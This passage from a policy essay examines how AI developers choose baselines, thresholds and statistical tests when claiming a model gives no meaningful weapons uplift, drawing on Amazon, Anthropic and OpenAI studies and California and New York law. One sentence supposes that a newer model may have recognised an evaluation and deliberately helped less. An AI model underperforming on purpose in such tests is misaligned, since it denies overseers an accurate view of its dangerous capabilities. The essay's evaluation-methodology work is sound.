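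Retraining the model was a strong feature of the study, since anyone who downloads open weights can do the same. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI itself said o3 was already close to the High threshold. OpenAI could also monitor o3's users and cut them off, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. The comparison with other open-weight models comes closer to measuring what an attacker would gain. However, this kind of baseline favours release whenever competitors' models are already strong, and it gives the last developer to release the easiest comparison.

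The comparison also depends on how the older models were set up. Infobae reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to organisations it approves. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge that gave no credit for refusals, it scored 78.3 percent and Astra scored 63.3 percent. A developer that used Astra as the baseline would find a gain of 15 points, although the underlying model is the same.

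On the day of that release, OpenAI also corrected one of SecureBio's results for Astra from 61.6 to 59.2 percent, because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. The error was small, but many differences between models are also small. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* rates a model above every previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests, but that ranking is useful only if the older models had the same tools.

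### Why public information can still leave someone stuck

Tax law is public, but people still pay advisers to find the rule that applies, recognise which of two conflicting guides is out of date, combine the rules into a plan for the client, and work out what went wrong when the tax office rejects the return. Finding, selecting, combining and troubleshooting are separate services. A client with unlimited time and patience might manage all four alone, but many clients would give up or make an expensive mistake.

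A language model can provide the same services for a technical project without revealing a secret. The Amazon researchers were concerned that a model might reduce the "time, skill, judgment, or tacit knowledge" a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. (Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by practice and seldom write down.) The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes its members' shared threshold in terms of help that reduces the expertise, resources or time an attacker needs.

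Troubleshooting is the hardest of the four services to find in a library. A manual can list common faults, but it can't describe what went wrong in a particular attempt. OpenAI's governance framework places some of these services in the lowest tier, including aggregating public information, identifying relevant literature and troubleshooting common failures. The next tier requires help similar to talking with an expert, including "accurate and successful troubleshooting". OpenAI is right that such help comes in degrees, but the degree depends on who receives it. A list of relevant papers may be trivial to a postdoctoral researcher but essential to someone who didn't know what to search for.

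The Amazon study tried to separate two of these kinds of help. Some participants wrote an attack plan with the model from the start, which measured help in creating a plan. Others wrote one with only a search engine and revised it with the model on a second day, which measured help in improving an existing plan. The distinction is useful because a model may be better at spotting faults than at designing something from nothing. But the second comparison was effectively between each person's revised plan and their own first-day plan. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work.

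Official bodies have also treated public information as harmless. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, reasoning that they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. The conclusion may have been correct for the models of the time, but this reason wasn't enough to establish it, because a model can make existing information much easier to use.

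A model can also go beyond public information and still give little or no uplift. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic gave the example of a model that offers information no search engine can find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Checking whether each fact in an answer is already online therefore doesn't measure uplift.

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. Many researchers think it is the right measure for deciding whether to release a model, and their argument is good. A company can't change what is already available. If attackers could do just as well with existing tools, withholding the model deprives legitimate users of a great deal and protects nobody.

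*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of omitting this comparison with an early classroom exercise, in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents "widely accessible". But they had no group working from the internet alone, so the exercise could not show how much of the students' progress was due to the chatbots. Two later studies included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Those studies used models from around 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the missing comparison group is still a flaw in the classroom exercise.

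A company that ignores its competitors may also achieve less than it hopes. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 to explain why it no longer promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. It wrote that if careful developers paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

If every company reasons this way, the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen this problem by 2025 and attached conditions to such reasoning. OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information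 to support the claim that they were stronger. Anthropic said that in a similar case it might lower its requirements, since its contribution to the risk would be small, but that it would acknowledge the total risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

These conditions are sensible, and they apply to reassurances too. A developer can fairly say that its model adds little to a dangerous situation, as long as it also says that the situation is dangerous.

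### How small steps add up

The measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2 percent of a group could complete a worrying task with the tools of 2021, 3 percent with today's search engines and literature but no AI, 10 percent with the best AI models already available to the public, and 12 percent with a new model.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Ratio | Rise in percentage points |
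|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 12% | 6 | 10 |
| Today's tools without AI | 3% | 12% | 4 | 9 |
| Today's public AI models | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 2 |

Every row is correct. If 1,000 people tried, releasing the new model would lead to 20 more successes than withholding it, and that is the number that matters for the release decision. But there would be 100 more successes than in 2021, which a government planning its defences needs to know. A press officer who says that the model "adds little to existing tools" is comparing it with withholding the model, when the audience may be asking how much the risk has grown since 2021.

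Now suppose that the public models improved over ten releases rather than in one jump, and that each release raised the success rate to 1.2 times its previous level. Starting from 2 percent, the rate goes to 2.4, then 2.9, then 3.5, and reaches about 12.4 percent after the tenth release. If each developer counted only a rise of at least half as meaningful, all ten could truthfully report no meaningful uplift over the previous model. Measured against 2021, the third release would already have passed that limit.

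The fixed baseline can also mislead. An eleventh model might be worse than the ones already out and get people to only 9 percent. Its uplift over the tools of 2021 would still be 4.5 times, but a company that blocked it for that reason would prevent very little harm, because a sensible attacker would use one of the better models.

### A fixed year or a moving one

The Frontier Model Forum calls the choice an open question. It warns that without a fixed year, the comparison could become a "shifting goalpost". As general resources improve, each new model's relative effect may stay the same or shrink, which can hide a dangerous rise in the models' absolute capabilities that may call for a response from society. But the Forum also notes that the surrounding risk changes over time, so a fixed year may be too inflexible to last.

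A comparison with a past year is also hard to test, because testers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in, say, 2021. They can switch off AI answers in the search engine, but searches will still return pages written since then, some of them by chatbots. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice". It kept the year to express its aim of understanding how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

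Anthropic's original 2023 approach avoids much of this difficulty. It updates the baseline for everything except AI models, so cheaper equipment and new papers don't count as uplift, and a company can't excuse its own model's uplift by pointing to a rival's chatbot. A tester can approximate this baseline by giving volunteers an ordinary search engine and forbidding them to use AI. It seems the best single baseline for a public reassurance, because the public mostly wants to know how AI has changed the danger. For the release decision, the company should add a comparison with the best models that attackers can already get.

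### How the statutes word it

Lawmakers have faced the same choice. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have held developers responsible for guarding against "critical harm". The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a model it covered. Whether it covered a model depended mainly on the computing power and money used to train it. Output from a smaller AI model could therefore have counted as public information, excusing the developer of a covered model that gave the same information.

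California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, closed most of that gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model of any size), so a developer can't invoke the exclusion by pointing out that another company's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also matters to anyone checking a reassurance, because the law's rule against false statements uses the same definition.

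One drawback of the change is that SB 53 no longer specifies who must be able to get the information. SB 1047 required that an ordinary person could, so a paper that only a specialist could locate might not have counted as public. SB 53's requirement of a similar form partly makes up for this, since facts scattered across forty papers are arguably not in a similar form to a single organised answer. Both texts also exclude only information, which leaves room to argue that help with a user's own failed attempt was never public in any form.

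SB 53 still leaves some cases unclear. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, a lawyer could argue that the website is now the source. A specialised biological design tool may not be general enough to be a foundation model, so its output might count as public. The exclusion also doesn't specify a year, so the baseline moves as non-AI sources improve, much as it did in Anthropic's first policy.

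When New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, the Act had no comparable exclusion for public information. Its test for harm done by other people was whether the developer's activities were a substantial factor in that harm. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Anyone relying on a public-information exclusion in New York would need to check whether the amended text includes the Californian wording.

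A company's own documents may use none of these definitions. Anthropic says its 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and that separate documents deal with the SB 53 definition. OpenAI's governance framework uses figures like those in SB 53, 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. So two statements that a model poses no catastrophic risk may differ in both the baseline and the size of harm they refer to.

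### Choosing and stating a baseline

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong, whether someone is drafting a statement or judging one.

1. What is the comparison for? A release decision needs today's tools, including AI. A claim about how far AI has changed the danger needs a baseline without AI.
2. What date does the baseline have? "Existing" and "currently available" go out of date as soon as somebody quotes them.
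3. Do other AI models count? If they do, the statement should name them and say whether their safeguards were on and whether they could search the web.
4. Did the comparison group really have that baseline, with as much time as the people using the model? A search engine that writes its own answers is an AI tool.
5. Would another reasonable baseline change the conclusion? If it would, the developer should publish both results.

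In the invented example, the last question reveals the problem. A developer could answer it in one sentence: "12 percent of participants succeeded with our model, against 10 percent with the best public AI models of October 2026 and 3 percent with a search engine and no AI." That takes hardly more room than "nothing beyond publicly available information", and it doesn't help an attacker with the task.

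## Setting the size that counts as meaningful

A developer that reports 12 percent success with its model, against 10 percent with the best public ones, has specified its baseline, but the reader still has to decide whether two percentage points is a meaningful difference. Most developers have left that to judgement. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not set a clear threshold for any of their individual biological tests, whereas Anthropic had. Amazon has since published a numerical rule, and applying Amazon's and Anthropic's rules to the same result can lead to opposite conclusions.

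### A tenth of the scale

Amazon's rule comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which reports the company's study of a pre-release model, run with outside weapons specialists from Nemesys Insights. The paper gives the sample as 527 participants in one place and 527 "red teams" in another. Participants wrote chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plans. Those who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Experts then scored each stage of the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and estimated the chance that each whole plan would work. They did not know which plans the model had helped with.

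Amazon calls uplift "material" when at least one of these measures meets two conditions. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for testing many measures at once. The average must also rise by at least 10 percent of the measure's range, which is ten percentage points for a probability or one point on an eleven-point scale. Both conditions must hold for creating a plan with the model and again for revising one.

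Only the radiological plans met this definition. In response, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Without a definition of "meaningful", someone would first have had to convince others that the result counted.

The size condition is a good idea because it keeps a trivial difference from counting as material just because the study was very large. Requiring uplift in both creation and revision is harder to defend in a reassurance, since an attacker may need only one kind of help and could use the model for whichever task it did well. In the chemical domain, the model improved existing plans on operational measures, such as the chance of avoiding the police, but not plans that people wrote from scratch. The paper says this uplift "approached the material threshold", and it recorded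 no material uplift for the domain. In at least one domain, creation and revision showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

Chance makes the double requirement stricter still. If the true rise on a measure is exactly 10 percent of its range, the measured rise will fall short of 10 percent about half the time, however many people take part. If this were true of both creation and revision, and their results were independent, both measured rises would reach 10 percent only about a quarter of the time. The real figure would differ because the two comparisons share some first-day plans. The correction for multiple measures also makes material uplift harder to find, because it divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. A study with 25 tests would need a result significant at 0.2 percent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues,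 2026) warns that this correction can hide real risks and asks researchers to publish the uncorrected results as well.

Amazon partly addresses this. A model qualifies by meeting every condition on just one of many measures, so without a correction some models would qualify by chance. The paper says that its combined conditions give confidence that any uplift is more than statistical noise. Guarding against chance results makes sense when the aim is to prove that a model is dangerous. But "no material uplift" then means only that every measure failed at least one condition, and each added condition makes that finding easier to reach. A rule meant to support reassurance would require uplift in either creation or revision, whereas this one requires it in both.

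The paper does not explain how it arrived at the 10 percent threshold, and on some measures the model could not have met it. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6 percent chance of causing the intended casualties. Even if plans made without the model averaged zero, the model would have raised these figures by less than 10 percentage points. It could still have met the threshold on other measures, such as accuracy.

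Yet the same paper uses a much lower number in a separate test of reliability. That test counts biological plans as reliable enough to worry about when their chance of causing mass casualties reaches 4 percent, a figure the researchers took from the record of past plots. A model that raised the chance from zero to 5 percent would cross that threshold but produce only half of a material rise. The test also uses the lower of the two expert panels' averages. The operational experts, who specialise in terrorism and crime, gave the biological plans 19.6 percent, but the technical experts gave them 2.6 percent, so the plans fell below the threshold.

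### A multiple of the baseline

The two margins in Anthropic's weapon-planning trial are ratios, 2.8 times and five times the internet group's score. Anthropic thought that risk would stay acceptable up to the lower margin and that the upper one marked significant additional risk. It also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold margin, but didn't define the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the increase in score divided by the score with the model. If so, a raw uplift of 0.8 is the same as a fivefold score, because going from 1 to 5 is an increase of 4, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8.

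The result for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times the baseline, not far above the 1.53 for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53. Anthropic still added the stricter protections, so it did not treat a result below its own 2.8 threshold as enough reason to go without them.

This caution was justified, because a ratio is only as reliable as its baseline. The internet group scored 25 percent, plus or minus 13. If the true baseline were 12 percent, Opus 4's score of 63 would be 5.25 times as high, above the threshold for significant additional risk. If it were 38 percent, the ratio would be about 1.7, the same as Sonnet 4's. The plus-or-minus figure may describe the spread between individual participants, in which case the average is more certain. But with only eight to ten people in a group, moving the baseline one standard error either way would put it between about 21 and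 29 percent, and the ratio between 3.0 and 2.2. The margin of 2.8 falls within that range.

Vaccaro and colleagues make the best case for ratios. A ratio has no units, so researchers can compare a quality score in one study with a completion rate in another, and most people understand "five times". If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a new ability that needs the highest scrutiny. This makes sense if the task is impossible without the model, but in a small trial a zero may be due to chance. If 5 percent of people could do the task alone, a group of ten would have no successes about 60 percent of the time, and a single success in the group with the model would then make the ratio infinite.

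Their example of the smallest effect that should worry anyone is five times the baseline, which is the same as Anthropic's upper threshold. Like Anthropic, they don't derive the figure. A model that raised people's success rate from 10 percent to 49 percent would fall just below this threshold.

Critics usually complain that a ratio means little without a base rate. A threefold rise could take the chance of success from one in a million to three in a million, or from 30 percent to 90. Anthropic did publish its baseline score of 25 percent, but Ho and Berg objected that outsiders could not tell where the multiples came from, or what a score of 25 percent meant, because the rubric was private. The base rate also limits the ratio. If scores stop at 100 percent, a comparison group that knows enough to score above 36 percent makes a threshold of 2.8 times the baseline impossible to reach. Doubling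 a rubric score also doesn't necessarily double the chance of success, just as a student whose exam mark rises from 20 to 40 may fail both times.

The table applies only the size part of each company's rule. We assume that Anthropic's scores run from 0 to 100. The first two results are invented.

| Result | Rise in percentage points | Ratio | At least 10 points (Amazon) | Above 2.8 times (Anthropic) |
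|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 | 3.0 | No | Yes |
| 40% to 55% | 15 | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 25% to 42% | 17 | 1.7 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4, 25% to 63% | 38 | 2.5 | Yes | No |

A rise from 1 to 3 percent is a tripling, which exceeds Anthropic's acceptable limit, but it covers only 2 percent of the scale, well below Amazon's threshold. For the two Claude models, the rules conflict in the opposite direction. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, easily meets Amazon's size condition. A company that could choose its rule after seeing the result could honestly clear all four.

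Anthropic has also used a lower multiple, in trials with experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4 reached 1.82 times the baseline and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, against a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had registered in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These were small trials without published confidence intervals, so both the closeness to the threshold and the later drop may be noise. The drop could also mean that the newer model recognised the test and deliberately helped less. A reader told only that Opus 4.5 was "below the threshold of 2" would not know how close it came.

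### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should start from the harm that people expect. For each route to an attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm that a success does. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it, added up over all the routes.

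In the earlier example, the model raised an attempt's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent. If somebody makes one attempt every ten years and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, expected deaths are 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 10 a year, without the model and 30 with it. The model adds 20 deaths a year, but it would add only 0.2 if a successful attack killed 100 people. If an attack killed 10,000 and the model also doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would reach 60 a year, 50 more than without it. Whether the rise matters therefore depends on the number of attempts and the harm a successful attack does. Neither Amazon's size rule nor Anthropic's includes these, and a trial can't measure them.

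The same researchers worked through the formula for cyberattacks, where incident reports and damage estimates gave them a starting point. For biology they assigned no values to N or h, concluding that the evidence was too thin. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed a success rate, and experts can't check their estimates of one against events. They also found no biological test that covered the whole path to an attack, had outside validation and was still hard enough to tell strong models apart. The researchers therefore described the evidence a shared threshold would need but did not set one.

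The formula is still useful without those values, because an attacker has to get through every stage, which makes P the product of the chances of success at each one. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and everything after it succeeds 1 percent of the time, so P is 0.5 percent. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the chance of success at that stage by 50 percentage points, but would raise P only to 1 percent. A model that only raised the chance of success after planning from 1 to 5 percent would raise P to 2.5 percent, although a tester would have measured a rise of only four percentage points.

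Anterola and colleagues think this resembles the present situation, with large gains in the early stages that depend on information and small, uncertain gains over the whole path. But they caution that simply multiplying the stages' probabilities understates the chance of success when an attacker can choose between several ways through a stage. They add that automated laboratories and biological design tools may be weakening the physical barriers that keep the overall chance low.

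### Anchoring the margin in consequences

Medical researchers have had a similar problem with pain scores and quality-of-life questionnaires. A drug may lower average pain by three points out of 100 without patients noticing. Researchers therefore look for the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients value and that would justify changing their treatment. A common method is to ask patients separately whether they feel better, then measure how much the scores changed among those who said "a little". In 1989 a team at McMaster University in Canada used this method on questionnaires for heart and lung disease and estimated the minimal important difference at about half a point per question on a seven-point scale. That estimate is based on patients' own experience, while Amazon's 10 percent has no comparable basis.

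Nobody can interview the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. But a developer can run the harm formula backwards. If X is the most extra harm that society would accept in a year, the margin D on the chance of success is

D = X ÷ (N × h)

With the same invented figures and a limit of one extra expected death a year, D is 0.1 percentage points, so a margin of 10 points would mean accepting 100 extra expected deaths a year. This doesn't show that Amazon's margin is reckless, since its experts were rating plans on paper, real attempts may be far rarer, and a released model has safeguards. But anyone who sets a margin implicitly accepts some combination of N, h and X, and should be able to say roughly what it is.

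Anthropic may have done something like this in private. It attributed its multiples to a "threat analysis" and said that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model. It did not explain in the system card how it got from the threat analysis to 2.8 and 5, so outsiders can't tell what level of harm those numbers represent.

A less expensive way to set the margin would be to compare the model with a familiar kind of help. Testers could give a third group of volunteers a few hours with a graduate student in the field, on a harmless stand-in task, and set the margin at some fraction of that group's improvement. Officials have almost no sense of how much to worry about ten points on a rubric, but they have a rough sense of how much they would worry if any stranger could call on a patient graduate student at any hour. Testers would still have to use judgement to choose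 the fraction, and a human tutor might be better than a model at some stages and worse at others.

The medical definition also refers to a change of treatment, and that part is easy to apply to AI. The margin should be the smallest rise at which the developer would add a safeguard or a health agency would change its plans. If none of the results under discussion would change what anyone does, the trial cannot support a decision at any margin.

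### Who should set it, and when

Patients help to define the minimal important difference because they live with the result. The public bears most of the harm from uplift, while the developer pays for safeguards and delay, so a developer that sets its own margin is deciding how much risk other people should accept. Scientists can estimate how far a model raises the chance of success, but they can't use that expertise to work out how many expected deaths are tolerable. That decision belongs with a body that answers to the public, such as a government AI institute working with health and security officials. The developer could propose the figure, since it knows its tests best.

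Researchers must set the margin before they have results. The Amazon paper says the same of its own criteria, which researchers should define before collecting data so that nobody can rationalise the outcome afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes run a secure register with restricted access. Developers would deposit their test designs there, and independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection began. If the entry included the margin, the institute could later confirm that the developer had not changed it, without revealing the dangerous parts of the test.

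Anthropic's 2026 policy, by contrast, no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. It calls for "a compelling argument" that there is no significant increase in the likelihood of catastrophic harm. An argument can draw on more evidence than a single trial, which is an advantage when the trials are as small as these. But a company that writes its argument after seeing the results can also adjust how much evidence it counts as compelling.

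A developer that fixes a margin in advance should still be free to be more cautious than the margin requires. With Opus 4, for example, Anthropic added protections even though the result was under its own limit. If a developer wants to be less cautious than its margin requires, it should have to explain why publicly.

### The case against a single number

Models of similar age can produce very different results on different tasks. The Amazon paper cites an earlier study in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on computer-based biology tasks, but the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant uplift. If the same margin were used for both kinds of task, one strict enough for laboratory work would make almost any chatbot look alarming on computer tasks, and a looser one could let serious help in a laboratory pass as trivial.

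An average also doesn't show who benefits. A rise of ten points could mean that everybody's plan got slightly better, or that one person in ten went from hopeless to capable, which would be much more dangerous. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at individual plans and reported, as Anterola and colleagues record, that none was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, which a comparison of group averages could not have shown.

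Developers can also design their tests to stay under a published limit. They can lower a ratio by giving the comparison group better tools, or lower a percentage of the range by choosing a scale with a very high maximum. Either choice can look reasonable to someone who sees only the final report. Limits go out of date too, and Amazon's researchers expect theirs to need recalibrating as baseline capabilities improve. And a limit with a decimal point may give readers more confidence than such thin evidence supports.

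These objections are strong against a single number for every task and attacker, but much weaker against a separate number for each test. A developer could set a small margin for the hands-on work that usually stops people and a larger one for planning. It could look at the most improved individuals as well as the average. It could also treat a result as meaningful if it exceeded either a limit in points or a limit on the ratio, since each catches cases that the other misses. This rule would produce false alarms, such as a tripling from one in a million, and the developer would have to explain why it dismissed them, preferably giving both success rates. A developer that writes "not meaningful" has already applied some limit, and most of the objections to a published number apply equally to an unwritten one.

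## Checking whether the evidence supports a "no"

After setting a margin, a developer still has to show that the true uplift is below it. Many reassurances rely instead on a trial that found "no significant difference" between people with the model and people without it. A small trial can produce that result even when the model helps a lot.

An equivalence test deals with this problem by reversing the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference and ask whether the data are strong enough to overturn that. In an equivalence test, they start by assuming that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to overturn that instead. Anyone can apply the test by reading a confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If U is the top of that range (the upper confidence limit)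 and D is the margin, the claim of "no meaningful uplift" stands only if

U < D

A full equivalence test also checks that the model doesn't make people much worse at the task, but that half isn't needed for a reassurance about weapons. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the uplift is meaningful. If the margin falls inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive. If the whole interval lies between zero and the margin, the model has given people a statistically significant advantage, but "no meaningful uplift" is still true.

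A strict threshold for statistical significance can work against safety here. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. That is sensible for a researcher claiming that AI helps people. But a developer could apply the same threshold to its own model's uplift, miss it, and report "no significant uplift" for a result that most scientists would call significant. The paper also recommends reporting the size of an effect with its confidence interval, which avoids the problem.

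### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial that Hindustan Times summarised as "no significant uplift" is good practice because its researchers published nearly everything a reader needs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory without technical instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

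The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, done with low-risk materials, that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, so the group with AI did slightly worse. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. This is not strong evidence that AI made no difference, because the P value doesn't show how large an effect the trial could have missed.

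Hong and colleagues put the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI at 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Whether this supports a "no" depends on the margin, meaning the smallest increase that would count as meaningful.

| Margin | Upper confidence limit | Does the trial support "no meaningful uplift"? |
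|---|---|---|
| Twice the internet group's rate | 2.62 times | No |
| 2.8 times (Anthropic's lower margin) | 2.62 times | Barely |
| 5 times (Anthropic's upper margin) | 2.62 times | Yes |
| 10 percentage points (Amazon's size condition) | About 7 points | Yes |

The seven-point figure comes from applying a standard formula to the published counts. The second row includes the word "barely" because a cruder formula that many researchers use puts the upper limit at 2.83, and because one more success in the group with AI would have raised that limit above 2.8 under either formula. Anthropic and Amazon designed their margins for written plans, not laboratory work, so the table is only an illustration.

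The ratio and the percentage-point difference give different impressions because so few people succeeded without AI that even doubling the success rate would raise it by less than seven points.

The trial is still informative. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, and the data exclude a rise of 15 points. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the researchers said that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. That seems a fair response, but it is a much weaker conclusion than "AI makes no difference to novices in the laboratory".

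### How many people it would take

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small. They had assumed that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups than they had assumed. Using the actual success rate in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

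To exclude a doubling, researchers would need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (a + b)² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × (ln D)²)

Here p is the success rate without AI, D is the margin as a ratio, a is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, and b is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance that the trial will rule out a rise as large as D. With p at 6.6 percent and D at 2, n is about 460 people per group, six times the size of the trial's actual groups. Many researchers use a 90 percent interval for equivalence tests, which lowers the requirement to about 365. Both figures assume that AI makes no difference. If AI raised the success rate by a fifth, which most people would probably accept as small, the trial would need about 780 people per group to show that the rise was less than a doubling.

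The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. The post's author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Either way, no developer is likely to run a 900-person trial before each release.

With a given number of participants, researchers can detect differences more easily by measuring something that happens more often. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, explains that this helped with some of the individual tasks, at which about half of the participants succeeded. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and the successes came about six days earlier with AI. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. But an attacker needs to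 complete the whole sequence, so a difference at one step is weaker evidence about the danger.

A claim of "no" also needs closer attention to people who dropped out or ignored the model. Some people in the AI group hardly used AI, and twenty-five participants across the trial left early or attended too few sessions. The main analysis counted those twenty-five as failures. That is cautious in a trial designed to show a benefit, because it makes a benefit harder to show, but it can be lenient in an equivalence test, because people who barely took part tend to make the two groups look alike. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the gap in success at growing cells widened to 79.7 against 62.5 percent and became statistically significant. A developer that relies on a null result should therefore publish the analyses of all participants and of regular attendees, and the claim should hold in both.

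### The later estimate of 1.4

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, there is about a one in eight chance that the true multiplier is above two.

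This post-hoc analysis is a better guide to what AI did for these novices than the ratio of 0.79, which would have changed a great deal if one or two people had been luckier. But the researchers chose it after the trial, and its precision comes from assuming that the effects on different tasks are related. Anyone quoting the 1.42 to argue for uplift, or the 0.79 to argue against it, would need to give the range as well.

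The researchers' own summaries differ slightly in strength. The paper's abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures, and adds that they were associated with a modest benefit. "Substantially" is vague, and if a doubling counts as substantial, the main result doesn't support the sentence. Active Site wrote that the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is more careful because it specifies the degree of confidence and denies only a large effect. Readers can use the published interval to put a number on "large".

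The result also reflects the AI models available at the time. Most participants' AI help came from models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Novices may also have become better at using AI since then. In the study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed attempt may be a good way to find out what went wrong.

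In its post, METR suggests running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests in between, on the grounds that rigorous trials take longer than the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers would then rely on a trial of an older model for most new models. METR accepts this when the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later, but not for irreversible releases.

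### Three earlier null results

Reassurances still cite older trials, such as the study OpenAI published in January 2024 of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and everyone spent up to five hours writing answers to five tasks about creating a biological threat. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

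"At most" makes this a claim about the upper limit. But OpenAI also acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and such a study can't easily show that an effect is at most mild.

Most of the public argument was about how OpenAI tested for significance. It had tested many differences at once, so it applied the Bonferroni correction, the same division of the significance threshold that makes Amazon's rule so strict. None of the differences was significant after that, though OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been if tested alone. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for cases where a researcher tries many comparisons and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had set out to answer one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and he thought it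 should have tested that directly.

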